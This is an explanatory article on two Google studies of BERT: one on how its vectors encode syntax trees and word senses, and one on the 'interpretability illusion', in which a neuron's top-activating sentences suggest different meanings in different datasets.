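# The geometry of BERT and the interpretability illusion: two Google studies of how a language model represents meaning

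## What are BERT's embeddings, neurons and directions?

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in October 2018. The name stands for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers. A transformer is the type of neural network that today's chatbots are also built on. BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text into a long list of numbers. It does not hold conversations, but other programs can use the numbers to answer questions or sort reviews into positive and negative. The numbers work well for such tasks, so they must contain a lot of information about the text, but nobody decided in advance what any one of them should stand for. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, try to find out what the numbers represent.

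Two papers from overlapping teams at Google studied how BERT represents meaning. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) treated BERT's lists of numbers as points in space and looked for grammar and word meaning in how the points were arranged. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what individual numbers in those lists mean. They found that a number could seem to have a clear meaning in one collection of text and an unrelated meaning in another. Both papers are written for readers who already know how BERT processes a sentence.

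### One sentence through the model

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 24 layers and 340 million. Most of the experiments in the two Google papers use BERT-base.

BERT's software first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. Common words are usually one token each, while a rare word becomes several. The software also adds a special token called CLS (for "classification") at the front and a separator token at the end. The sentence "The dog began to bark." becomes eight tokens, counting the full stop and the two special tokens.

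Each token then gets a starting vector of 768 numbers. This is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for the passage it belongs to, since BERT can take in two passages at once. At this stage, the vector for "bark" doesn't distinguish the sound a dog makes from the outside of a tree.

The twelve layers change that by moving information between tokens, using a mechanism called attention. BERT-base has twelve attention heads per layer, and each head computes an attention value for every ordered pair of tokens. The value sets how much the second token contributes to the first token's new vector, so the vector for "bark" can take in information from "dog". BERT is called "bidirectional" because a token can take in information from words on either side of it. A feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. The layer's output, like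 its input, is eight vectors of 768 numbers, called hidden states. Together, the twelve layers produce 96 hidden states and, for each ordered pair of tokens, 144 attention values (one per head in each layer). Coenen and colleagues look for grammatical information in both the hidden states and the attention values.

A context embedding is the vector for a word as used in a particular sentence. If the word is a single token, its context embedding is its hidden state at the layer the researcher chooses.

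Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, without grammar diagrams or a dictionary. They selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the surrounding text. In a second task, the model predicted from the CLS token's final hidden state whether one passage followed another in the source. Any grammar in the hidden states is therefore there because it was useful for these tasks or came along with something that was.

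Researchers often need one vector for a whole sentence. Devlin and colleagues use the final hidden state of the CLS token for this when they adapt BERT to a classification task, but they warn in a footnote that without fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation. In the 2021 paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues rely on this vector without fine-tuning BERT. They justify this by noting that it is the default in the popular HuggingFace software and that the vectors form coherent clusters when plotted. The clusters are decent evidence that the vector holds information about a sentence's content. But CLS is an unusual token with its own training task, so results about it may not carry over to the hidden states of ordinary words.

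### Directions, dot products and subspaces

Suppose hidden states had three numbers instead of 768, and that two sentences had the vectors a = (2, 1, 0) and b = (0, 3, 4). A direction is a line through this space, which one can specify with another vector, say d = (0, 0.6, 0.8). To find out how far a sentence lies along the direction, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This is the dot product, and it serves as the sentence's score:

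- a · d = 2×0 + 1×0.6 + 0×0.8 = 0.6
- b · d = 0×0 + 3×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 5.0

Sentence b scores much higher. If sentences about music tended to score high on d and other sentences low, a researcher might call d a music direction.

Picking out a single coordinate is one way of choosing a direction. For example, the dot product of a three-number vector with the direction (1, 0, 0) is the vector's first number. Bolukbasi and colleagues define a "neuron" this way, as a vector with a 1 in one place and zeros in the other 767. Their main example, neuron 221, is one coordinate of the CLS token's final hidden state. They also test randomly chosen directions, which mix all 768 coordinates.

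Several directions together span a subspace. In the toy example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span a flat plane, and projecting a vector onto that plane means replacing its third number with zero. Sentence b then becomes (0, 3, 0), and so would a sentence at (0, 3, −7), although the two are far apart in the full space. One vector can hold two kinds of information without mixing them up if each kind has its own subspace. Coenen and colleagues suggest this arrangement for grammar and word sense. Any set of directions can span a subspace, including directions that don't line up with the coordinates.

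Nobody can visualise 768 dimensions, so both papers use methods that reduce the points to a picture. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the few perpendicular directions along which they vary most. UMAP arranges the points so that near neighbours in the original space stay near each other, but it distorts larger distances. Coenen and colleagues use PCA to plot grammatical structure and UMAP to plot word senses. A gap between two clusters in a UMAP plot is a reason to take further measurements, but the width of the gap means little.

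### Two different things called neurons

The word "neuron" causes trouble here, because researchers use it for two different parts of a transformer.

Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a hidden-state coordinate, one of the 768 numbers that a layer outputs for each token. The word can also mean a unit inside the feed-forward block, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP. In BERT-base, this block multiplies a token's vector by a matrix of weights to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and then uses a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 numbers after the nonlinear step is the output of one MLP neuron, so BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons across its twelve layers.

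There is a reason to expect the two to behave differently. The nonlinear function acts on every MLP neuron separately, so the network's design singles out those units, and training has some incentive to give each of them a job. Hidden-state coordinates have a much weaker claim to be special. The weight matrices that read a hidden state can pick up a mixture of coordinates as easily as a single one. One could even rotate the axes of the space, adjust the weights to match, and be left with nearly the same model. (Only nearly, because BERT also has a normalisation step that rescales each coordinate separately.)

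Most recent work on neurons concerns the MLP kind. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to break a model's activity into more readable parts. The 2021 finding that hidden-state coordinates are hard to interpret is about a different kind of neuron, so it does not conflict with this result or, by itself, count against MLP neurons.

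### What a probe can show

Much of the evidence about BERT comes from probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property of the text from another network's internal values. The researcher runs sentences through BERT, leaving it unchanged, records the hidden states, and trains the probe to predict, for instance, whether each word is a noun. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences it did not see in training.

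According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), researchers usually argue that a model implicitly encodes syntax if a syntactic probe does well. Hewitt (2019) says in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a probe can show whether a model encodes something in a form that this particular probe can extract, but cannot settle whether the model has learned it.

A good probe score also doesn't mean that the model uses the information. A probe that predicts a word's position in the sentence from an early hidden state should do well, because BERT adds position to the starting vectors. It would do just as well if every later layer ignored position. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing it in the hidden state and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.

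A probe can also do well for reasons largely unrelated to what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) includes probing among the methods that can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. A probe's score is therefore most informative when compared with the same probe's score on something that cannot have learned the property.

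### The structural probe and its squared distances

The 2019 Google paper built on a probe by Hewitt and Manning (2019). In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, they asked whether BERT's hidden states contain whole grammar diagrams or only separate facts about single words.

These diagrams are dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In Hewitt's example, "The chef who went to the store was out of food," the word "store" comes directly before "was", but the chef has run out of food. In the tree, "chef" is therefore one link away from "was", while "store" is four links away. The number of links between two words is their tree distance. The tree can be rebuilt from the distances between all pairs of words, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

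Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that would turn distances between BERT's vectors into tree distances. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the context embeddings of two words in a sentence, the probe's prediction for their tree distance is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe subtracts one word's vector from the other's, multiplies the result by the matrix B, and takes the squared length as the predicted tree distance. Training adjusts B to minimise the average gap between predicted and true tree distance over all pairs of words in the training sentences, which came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text with grammatical annotations. The probe is quite restrictive because it has to use the same B for every sentence, and B can only stretch, rotate or discard parts of the space.

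Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by connecting the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance, then counting how many of the true links that tree contained. They also measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Their comparisons included ELMo, an older language model.

| What the probe worked from | True links recovered | Correlation with tree distance |
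|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7% | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors, mixed by an untrained network | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| No vectors: link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |

The untrained network is the baseline. It recovers well over half of the links, so a score of 60% would not have been evidence that training had taught a model grammar. BERT-large beats it by about 22 percentage points, a difference that is hard to attribute to the probe alone. The study does not include an intervention, so it does not show whether BERT uses these distances when it fills in a missing word.

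B can also map the vectors into a smaller space. Hewitt and Manning found that accuracy stopped improving once that space had 64 or 128 dimensions, compared with 768 in the hidden state of BERT-base and 1,024 in that of BERT-large. So the tree information fits into a fairly small part of the hidden state. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls this part the syntactic subspace. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) applies the same probe to language models, with the smaller space fixed at 64 dimensions.

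Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance consistently fitted better than ordinary distance, but they could not say why. With the square, a perfect probe would place "chef" and "was" 1 unit apart and "store" and "was" only 2 units apart, because 2² = 4. The result was surprising because squared distances do not add up as ordinary distances do. If three points lie in a row, one unit apart, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the squares of the two steps add up to only 2. Squaring does not change which words count as closest, so the links recovered from a given set of predictions stay the same. Hewitt and Manning suggested that squaring might help because of how the training procedure adjusts B, and left the question for future work. Coenen and colleagues answered it with a geometric argument about how trees fit into space.

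### The authors

Andy Coenen, Emily Reif, Ann Yuan, Adam Pearce, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg wrote both Google papers, with Been Kim on the first and Tolga Bolukbasi on the second. The first paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, and the second came out as a preprint in April 2021.

Viégas and Wattenberg led Google's People + AI Research group, or PAIR. They announced it in *PAIR* (2017) as an effort to study and redesign how people interact with AI systems, and on the same day released two tools for inspecting training data. Both specialise in data visualisation, which helps explain why the BERT papers contain so many pictures. Google PAIR also published an illustrated companion to the 2019 paper explaining the geometry of trees.

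The two have since become professors of computer science at Harvard, Wattenberg in fall 2021 and Viégas in spring 2022, according to the university's announcement, *Trailblazing visualization experts to join Harvard faculty*. They run the Insight + Interaction Lab there and have kept positions at Google. The lab has built a dashboard that shows chatbot users what the model's internal values imply about their age, gender and class, according to Wattenberg's profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

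## How does BERT fit grammar and word sense into the same vectors?

Coenen and colleagues solved Hewitt and Manning's puzzle about squared distances by showing that squared distances can reproduce any tree, while ordinary distances cannot reproduce a tree that branches. They then measured how closely BERT's vectors match this geometry, looked for word senses in the same vectors, and conjectured that grammar and sense occupy separate subspaces. The geometric argument holds up well, but the case for separate subspaces is much weaker, and later work supports only part of it.

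### Why squared distances suit trees

If a tree's root has three children, the nodes cannot be placed so that straight-line distance equals tree distance. Each child is one link from the root and two links from each of the other children. The first two children would have to be 1 unit from the root and 2 units from each other, which is possible only if the root lies halfway between them. The same is true of the first and third children, so the second and third would both lie directly opposite the first, at the same point, although they should be 2 units apart.

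Using squared distances solves this problem. If the root is at 0 and the children are at e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0) and e₃ = (0, 0, 1), each child is 1 unit from the root. The first two children differ by (1, −1, 0), whose squared length is 1² + 1² = 2, and the squared distance between every other pair of children is also 2. Coenen and colleagues call such a placement a Pythagorean embedding.

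Every tree has one. Give each link its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and place each word by starting at the root and taking one unit step per link. Getting from word x to word y then takes one step for each of the m links between them. The steps are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = 1² + 1² + … + 1² = m

where f(x) is the position of x. A tree of n words has n − 1 links and so needs n − 1 dimensions. A 25-word sentence needs only 24.

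Two is also the smallest exponent that works for every tree. With an exponent of 1.5, two children of the same root would have to be about 1.59 units apart, a squared distance of 2.52. Among any five points at distance 1 from a root, at least one pair has a squared distance of 2.5 or less, so this exponent fails for a root with five children. Exponents closer to 2 also fail once the root has enough children. Exponents above 2 work, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no simple way to picture the result.

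This explains why Hewitt and Manning's probe could fit trees with squared distances, but not how training would lead BERT to give every link its own perpendicular direction. Coenen and colleagues point out that BERT may not need a careful arrangement, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If each word sits at its parent's position plus a random step of about unit length, the squared distances between words will roughly match their distances in the tree.

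How roughly depends on the number of dimensions, d. Let each coordinate of each step be a normal random variable with mean 0 and variance 1/d. A path of m links adds up m steps, so each coordinate of the total has variance m/d. The squared distance is then m/d times the sum of d squared standard normal variables. That sum has mean d and variance 2d, which gives the squared distance a mean of m and a standard deviation of

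(m/d) × √(2d) = m√(2/d)

For a tree distance of 4 in 1,024 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.18. The paper gives a different formula, √(m/2k), without defining k. This appears to be a mistake, since it does not follow from the previous line of the proof, but the argument still holds with the correct formula. In 64 dimensions, which were enough for Hewitt and Manning's probe, the standard deviation would be about 0.71. Random steps are a rougher approximation in that case, though BERT's trees are not exact either.

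### Grammar in attention values and link lengths

Coenen and colleagues also looked for grammatical links between words in BERT's attention values. For each ordered pair of tokens in sentences from the Penn Treebank, they put BERT-base's 144 attention values into a list, then trained two linear classifiers on these lists. The first distinguished linked pairs from unlinked pairs with 85.8% accuracy, on data with equal numbers of each. The second identified the type of link, out of 30 types, with 71.9% accuracy. Always guessing the most common type, which joins a preposition to the word it modifies, would have been right about 12% of the time.

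The first classifier is further from a working parser than its accuracy suggests. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words but only 19 links. If the classifier made errors equally often on linked and unlinked pairs, it would find about 16 of the links and report another 24 that don't exist. Coenen and colleagues weren't trying to build a parser, but they give no score for an untrained network or for a classifier given only the distance between two words. Some of the accuracy may come from word order. The second classifier identified 95% of the links between nouns and determiners such as "the", which usually stand close together, but only 8% of the links to adverbial clauses, which tend to span more words and are also rarer.

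The team took hidden states from layer 16 of BERT-large, applied Hewitt and Manning's probe and plotted the result. The plots look like flattened Pythagorean embeddings, not randomly scattered points. Some of this resemblance comes from the probe, which Hewitt and Manning trained to produce tree-like distances.

In an ideal Pythagorean embedding, every link has a squared length of 1. In BERT, the average squared length varied by type of link, from about 1.2 for types such as links to adverbial clauses to about 2.5 for types such as links inside fixed multiword expressions. Coenen and colleagues suggested that BERT's representation of grammar includes quantitative information that dependency trees leave out.

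A test on newer models supports this. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. They then measured distances in questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In all three kinds of question, the pronoun before the last verb is one link from that verb. But at most layers of every model, the two words were farther apart in the second kind than in the first, and closer together in the third than in the first. The extra "to" could explain the greater distance in the second kind, but not the smaller distance in the third. Chen and Chin favour an explanation from Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar, in which a clause with a tensed verb is a more self-contained unit.

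The third question differs in another way, because its verb is tensed and has a subject in the matching form. To deal with this, Chen and Chin replaced the hidden state of the main verb ("expect", say) with that of a verb that takes the other kind of clause, without changing the words of the sentence. In 8 of the 13 models, all the distances they tracked moved in the predicted directions, so information about the clause affects later hidden states in those models. Chen and Chin leave open whether it also affects the words the models produce.

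Structural probes also tend to link words that stand close together, even when grammar doesn't connect them. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues tested the probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025). The probes recovered grammatical links far better than simple baselines. But in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", they tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". Accuracy also fell for deeply nested structures, but the predictability of the words hardly affected it.

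*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* breaks the scores down by type of link in five models, including BERT-base. Probes do worse on links that span more words, and on links whose head (the word the other depends on) can be many kinds of word. In BERT-base, these factors account for about 74% of the variation in scores between types.

The breakdown also shows that the link lengths from 2019 are a poor guide to how well a probe can recover a link. Multiword expressions had some of the longest links in 2019 but are among the best recovered in 2026, while adverbial clauses had some of the shortest and are among the worst recovered. This can happen because a probe recovers a link whenever it is shorter than the alternatives, whatever its absolute length.

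### The hyperbolic alternative

Some researchers think trees belong in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. The number of nodes in a branching tree also grows exponentially with depth. In *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021), Chen, Fu and colleagues built a structural probe that maps BERT's vectors into a 64-dimensional hyperbolic ball. It recovered 83.7% of links from layer 7 of BERT-base, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary probe.

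A more flexible probe could get a higher score by learning grammar for itself. If that had happened, the hyperbolic probe should also have done better than the ordinary probe on word vectors that contain no information about context. It did slightly worse on them, finding 25.8% of links against the ordinary probe's 26.8%. When Chen and colleagues gradually flattened the space, the scores converged on those of the ordinary probe, so the curvature seems to matter.

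This is decent evidence that a curved space fits BERT's trees better when dimensions are limited. It isn't evidence against the Pythagorean account itself, because the hyperbolic probe also uses squared distances, and flat space can hold any tree under that measure if it has enough dimensions. Chen and colleagues say they cannot conclude that BERT's grammar is really hyperbolic.

### Word senses

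Coenen and colleagues built a tool to look for word senses. It finds 1,000 sentences containing a chosen word in the introductions of Wikipedia articles, then plots the word's context embeddings with UMAP. The plot for "die" has well-separated clusters for three meanings. Within one cluster, position varies with the number of people dying.

Since UMAP can exaggerate gaps, the team also ran a numerical test. They used SemCor, a body of text in which people have labelled words with senses from the dictionary WordNet. For each sense, they calculated the average, or centroid, of BERT-base's context embeddings. They then gave each word in a separate test set the sense whose centroid was nearest to the word's embedding. The F1 score, which equals accuracy when a system answers every item, was 71.1. Always guessing the most common sense scored 64.8, and an earlier experiment with ELMo had scored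 70.1.

The result was a record at the time, but it is less impressive than the plots. One reason is that WordNet divides senses very finely, which makes them much harder to separate than the main meanings of "die". For instance, it has one sense of "week" for any seven consecutive days and another for seven days starting on a Sunday.

Current models are far better at choosing senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave models a sentence and WordNet's list of senses for one of its words. Claude Fable 5 chose the labelled sense 85.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 85.4%, while always choosing the most common sense would have scored 58.9%. The test leaves out words with only one sense, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2019. Many of the remaining errors were mistakes in the labels. After experts corrected the labels, the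 same answers from GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%. Older systems built specially for the task mostly gained only 3 or 4 points from the corrections, so bad labels probably explain just a small part of BERT's errors.

These scores measure models' answers. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) points out that such tests don't show whether the senses are already separate in a model's vectors. Philippov and colleagues also supply the list of senses. Someone looking at the "die" plot is doing a different task, sorting sentences into senses without a list. *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) covers that task, but with models from 2024.

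### Mixing two senses in one sentence

If context determines where a word's vector lies, changing the context should move it. Coenen and colleagues tested this with 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. One pair contains "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach". The researchers ran each sentence on its own through BERT-base, then joined the two with "and" and ran the combined sentence. In both cases, they compared the word's vector with the centroids of its correct sense and the other sense.

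Joining the sentences moved the vectors towards the wrong sense at every layer. In the final layer, the share of words closer to the wrong centroid rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Adding a random sentence instead had no such effect, so the extra length alone wasn't the cause. This is one of the best experiments in the paper because it changes the input and checks a prediction, instead of only reading information out of the vectors.

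The 2.43% error rate makes BERT look more accurate than it is, because there were only two senses to choose from and each centroid was an average over all uses of the word in that sense, apparently including the sentence under test. The comparison with 8.23% is more useful. More than nine in ten words still stayed closer to the right sense, and adding a random sentence made no difference, so Coenen and colleagues went too far in concluding that tokens "indiscriminately absorb meaning from all neighbors". The shift might come mainly from the second copy of the same word, which a random sentence would usually lack.

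### Does each kind of information have its own subspace?

To look for a subspace for word sense, Coenen and colleagues trained a matrix to move a word's vectors closer together when the word was used in the same sense and farther apart when the senses differed. They repeated the nearest-centroid test on the transformed vectors, using matrices with different numbers of output dimensions. As a control, they used random matrices of the same shapes.

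| Dimensions kept | Accuracy with trained matrix | Accuracy with random matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 71.26% | 70.74% |
| 128 | 71.21% | 69.56% |
| 64 | 70.19% | 68.00% |
| 16 | 65.34% | 61.01% |

Cutting the vectors from 768 dimensions to 128 lowers the score by almost nothing with the trained matrix and by little more than a point with the random one. Random projections tend to preserve distances fairly well, so a nearest-centroid test can still work even if information about word sense is spread over the whole space. The trained matrix does clearly better than the random one when fewer dimensions remain, so some directions carry more information about sense than others, but this doesn't establish that sense has a separate subspace.

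An appendix to the paper compares the sense probe, A, with Hewitt and Manning's grammar probe, B. If each row of a probe's matrix is a direction that the probe measures, the entries of ABᵀ are the dot products of A's directions with B's. These entries would all be zero if the two subspaces were perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues looked at the singular values of ABᵀ, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along its main axes. The singular values fell towards zero faster than those of A or B alone, which they took as a sign that the probes are orthogonal.

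Two identical probes would pass the same test. Suppose B has singular values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying B by its own transpose squares them, giving 1, 0.25 and 0.01. These fall faster than the originals, although both probes measure the same directions. A better test would check whether the product's singular values are smaller than those of a product of unrelated probes of the same size and strength.

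Limisiewicz and Mareček used a more convincing method in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020). Any structural probe is equivalent to rotating the space and then stretching or shrinking each axis. They trained probes for several tasks together, with one shared rotation but separate stretching factors, and counted the axes each pair of tasks had in common. The tasks included predicting tree distance and predicting how far apart two words are in WordNet's hierarchy of categories, in which a dog is a kind of animal.

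At layer 16 of BERT-large, the grammar task used 126 of the 1,024 axes and the WordNet task used 131, with no overlap. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 16 axes. The grammar task shared 30 axes with a task based on randomly generated trees, close to the 32 expected by chance, so the method doesn't put every pair of tasks on separate axes.

This is good evidence that BERT-large keeps grammar apart from one kind of word meaning in its middle layers. It doesn't settle whether the model also keeps grammar apart from word sense, because Limisiewicz and Mareček looked words up by their dictionary form. Their task therefore concerns what a word usually refers to, whatever its sense in the sentence. The separation also almost vanishes in BERT-large's top layer. In BERT-base, Coenen and colleagues' sense classifier did best on the final layer, where grammar and word meaning would overlap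 most if the two models are alike.

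## Why did one BERT neuron seem to mean different things in different texts?

Bolukbasi and colleagues searched different kinds of text for the passages that scored highest on neuron 221, a coordinate of BERT-base's final CLS vector. The highest-scoring questions from the website Quora asked what songs mean, the highest-scoring Wikipedia passages began with dates, and the highest-scoring sentences from novels showed characters handling objects. A researcher who searched only the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a song-meaning neuron.

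They call this an interpretability illusion because a consistent pattern in one dataset suggests a meaning for a neuron that doesn't hold in other datasets. The illusion can mislead researchers, who often work out what a neuron does by reading the sentences that activate it most.

### The blind test

The team ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base without fine-tuning and kept the final CLS vector for each. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia, novels, and QNLI, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia passages. For a given neuron, the team grouped the ten highest-scoring sentences from each dataset into a set. The datasets averaged about 156,000 sentences, so a set was less than 0.01% of a typical dataset.

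The study also used control sets, some made up of the ten sentences that scored highest on a random direction and others of ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators read all the sets and looked for patterns. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether a set was based on a neuron, a random direction or random choice.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that the 2021 paper gives no confidence intervals. The ranges in the last column below come from applying Wilson's formula for proportions to the number of sets.

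| How the ten sentences were selected | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The gap between the top-activating sets and the random sentences is large enough to establish even with this small sample. The comparison between neurons and random directions is less certain. The true rate at which annotators find patterns could be anywhere from about 23 percentage points lower for neurons than for random directions to about 18 points higher. Still, the annotators found patterns for about four in five random directions, so finding a pattern is very weak evidence that a neuron is special.

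On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. It isn't clear how this figure fits with the table, which divides its 25 neurons among the datasets. That would give each neuron a single set, but counting a neuron's distinct patterns requires sets from several datasets. The 2.5 may come from a different group of annotations. Neuron 221 shows that a neuron can have different patterns in different datasets, but it is harder to say how typical this is.

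Researchers had already seen something similar in image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found no distinction between single high-level units and random combinations of them. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) did find one with a stricter measure, which compared the parts of an image where a unit was active with the parts that showed a particular concept. For most concepts, single units matched better than directions produced by randomly rotating the axes. Those units are more like MLP neurons than hidden-state coordinates, so BERT's coordinates might not pass the same test. But the two studies show that two kinds of direction can look equally meaningful in their top examples and still differ when measured more carefully.

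### Datasets occupy different regions

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes for the illusion. One is that BERT puts sentences from different datasets in different parts of its space. An independent study, *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), supports this. It found that sentence vectors from BERT-base form clusters that match the type of text, even when the clustering method isn't given the types. About 88% of sentences were in a cluster where their own type of text was the most common.

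A little algebra shows why this matters. Let x be a sentence's vector, d the direction, and μ the average vector of the dataset. The sentence's score is

x · d = μ · d + (x − μ) · d

The first term is the same for every sentence in the dataset, so the top ten depend only on how each sentence differs from the dataset's average. Suppose Quora questions average −2 on some neuron and sentences from novels average 3. A question about a song could score 1, the highest of any Quora question, and still score lower than an average sentence from a novel. "Responds to questions about songs" would then describe differences among Quora questions but would be a bad description of the neuron in general.

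Datasets also differ in what they contain. Novels contain few questions about what a song means, so a neuron that responds most strongly to such questions would have other sentences at the top of its list for novels. Separate top-ten lists for each dataset can't distinguish this neuron from one with several unrelated meanings. A researcher could tell them apart by comparing scores across datasets, or by writing song questions in the style of a novel and seeing how they score. The 2021 paper's abstract makes the related point that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences.

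Another possible explanation for unrelated patterns is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions.

### The end of a direction tends to catch a cluster

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ between datasets, but not why random directions produce patterns at all. The paper attributes that to clusters within each dataset. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and similar vectors have similar scores on any direction. If one question about song lyrics scores very high, other questions about song lyrics probably do too.

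Suppose a dataset has 100 clusters of 100 sentences each. On some direction, the clusters' average scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences within each cluster vary around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest cluster average would typically be about 2.5 and the second highest about 2.1. The tenth-highest sentence in the top cluster would score about 2.9, roughly the same as the highest sentence in the second cluster. One or two clusters would therefore supply most of the ten highest-scoring sentences. Ten sentences picked at random would usually come from nine or ten different clusters.

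The direction in this example need not mean anything. For any direction, some cluster of sentences will lie farthest along it, and a person who reads ten sentences from that cluster will see what they have in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this explanation with a locality score, which measures how closely a set of sentences clusters in BERT's space. Top-activating sentences scored 0.026, against a baseline of 0.010. The higher score supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the 80% pattern rate comes from clustering.

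The team also checked whether a few unusual sentences were making many directions look meaningful by topping one list after another. A sentence whose vector x is far from the dataset's average μ can get extreme scores on many directions d, because (x − μ) · d grows with the length of x − μ. In the Quora dataset, the most distant 1% of sentences supplied 48% of the top activations. The illusion remained when the team removed these sentences, so outliers aren't needed to produce it.

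### Readers and top-ten lists

The last cause the paper gives is the annotators, who differed in how readily they saw patterns. People can find a theme in almost any ten sentences if they are willing to make it vague enough. But both annotators found a pattern in just 14% of the random sentence sets, so this tendency accounts for only a small part of the 80%. Most of the patterns are probably real similarities between the sentences. The mistake is to take a similarity among ten sentences as the meaning of the neuron.

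Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, suggest another cause, which is that researchers look only at inputs that activate a neuron strongly. In their example, a neuron is active for images of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not for images of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" is the right description, but "animal" also fits every image that activates the neuron. Researchers would find the error only by checking the other three images, which also show animals.

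The same problem applies to neuron 221. Its top Quora questions could be described as "questions about what songs mean", "questions about songs" or "questions about what something means". Choosing between these descriptions would require checking the scores of other questions about songs and other questions about meaning.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a neuron. They altered the labels marking which inputs contained a concept and checked whether the score fell, as it should with a good measure. One test removed half of the correct labels, which made the concept too narrow, and the other added extra labels, which made it too broad. Only five measures passed both tests, including the ordinary correlation between the labels and the neuron's activity. Scoring a description only on inputs that strongly activated the neuron failed.

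### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

The illusion doesn't mean that BERT's directions never have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept that a direction might represent:

- A local concept describes a group of similar sentences, such as the cluster at the far end of a direction, but not the direction as a whole.
- A dataset-level concept varies along the direction throughout one dataset, but not necessarily in others.
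- A global concept varies along the direction in every dataset.

You can't tell from the ten highest-scoring sentences whether a neuron tracks a concept across the whole dataset or only has a cluster of examples at the top, because those sentences all come from one end of the direction. For example, suppose you sort a dataset's sentences by their score on a neuron and divide them into five equal groups, from lowest to highest. If the word "song" appears 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 times per thousand sentences in the five groups, the neuron tracks the word across the whole dataset. If the counts are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 30, songs only cluster at the top, though the top ten sentences might look the same in both cases.

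The team used word frequencies to look for concepts that extend beyond a neuron's highest activations. For many pairs of a neuron and a word, they checked whether the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's value increased. About 23–30% of pairs showed a steady change within a single dataset, depending on the dataset, but only 1.9% did so in all four. A trend found in one of these datasets therefore has only about a 6–8% chance of holding in all of them.

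If the results in the four datasets were independent, about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all four (the product of the four rates). The observed rate is nearly four times as high, which suggests that some global directions exist.

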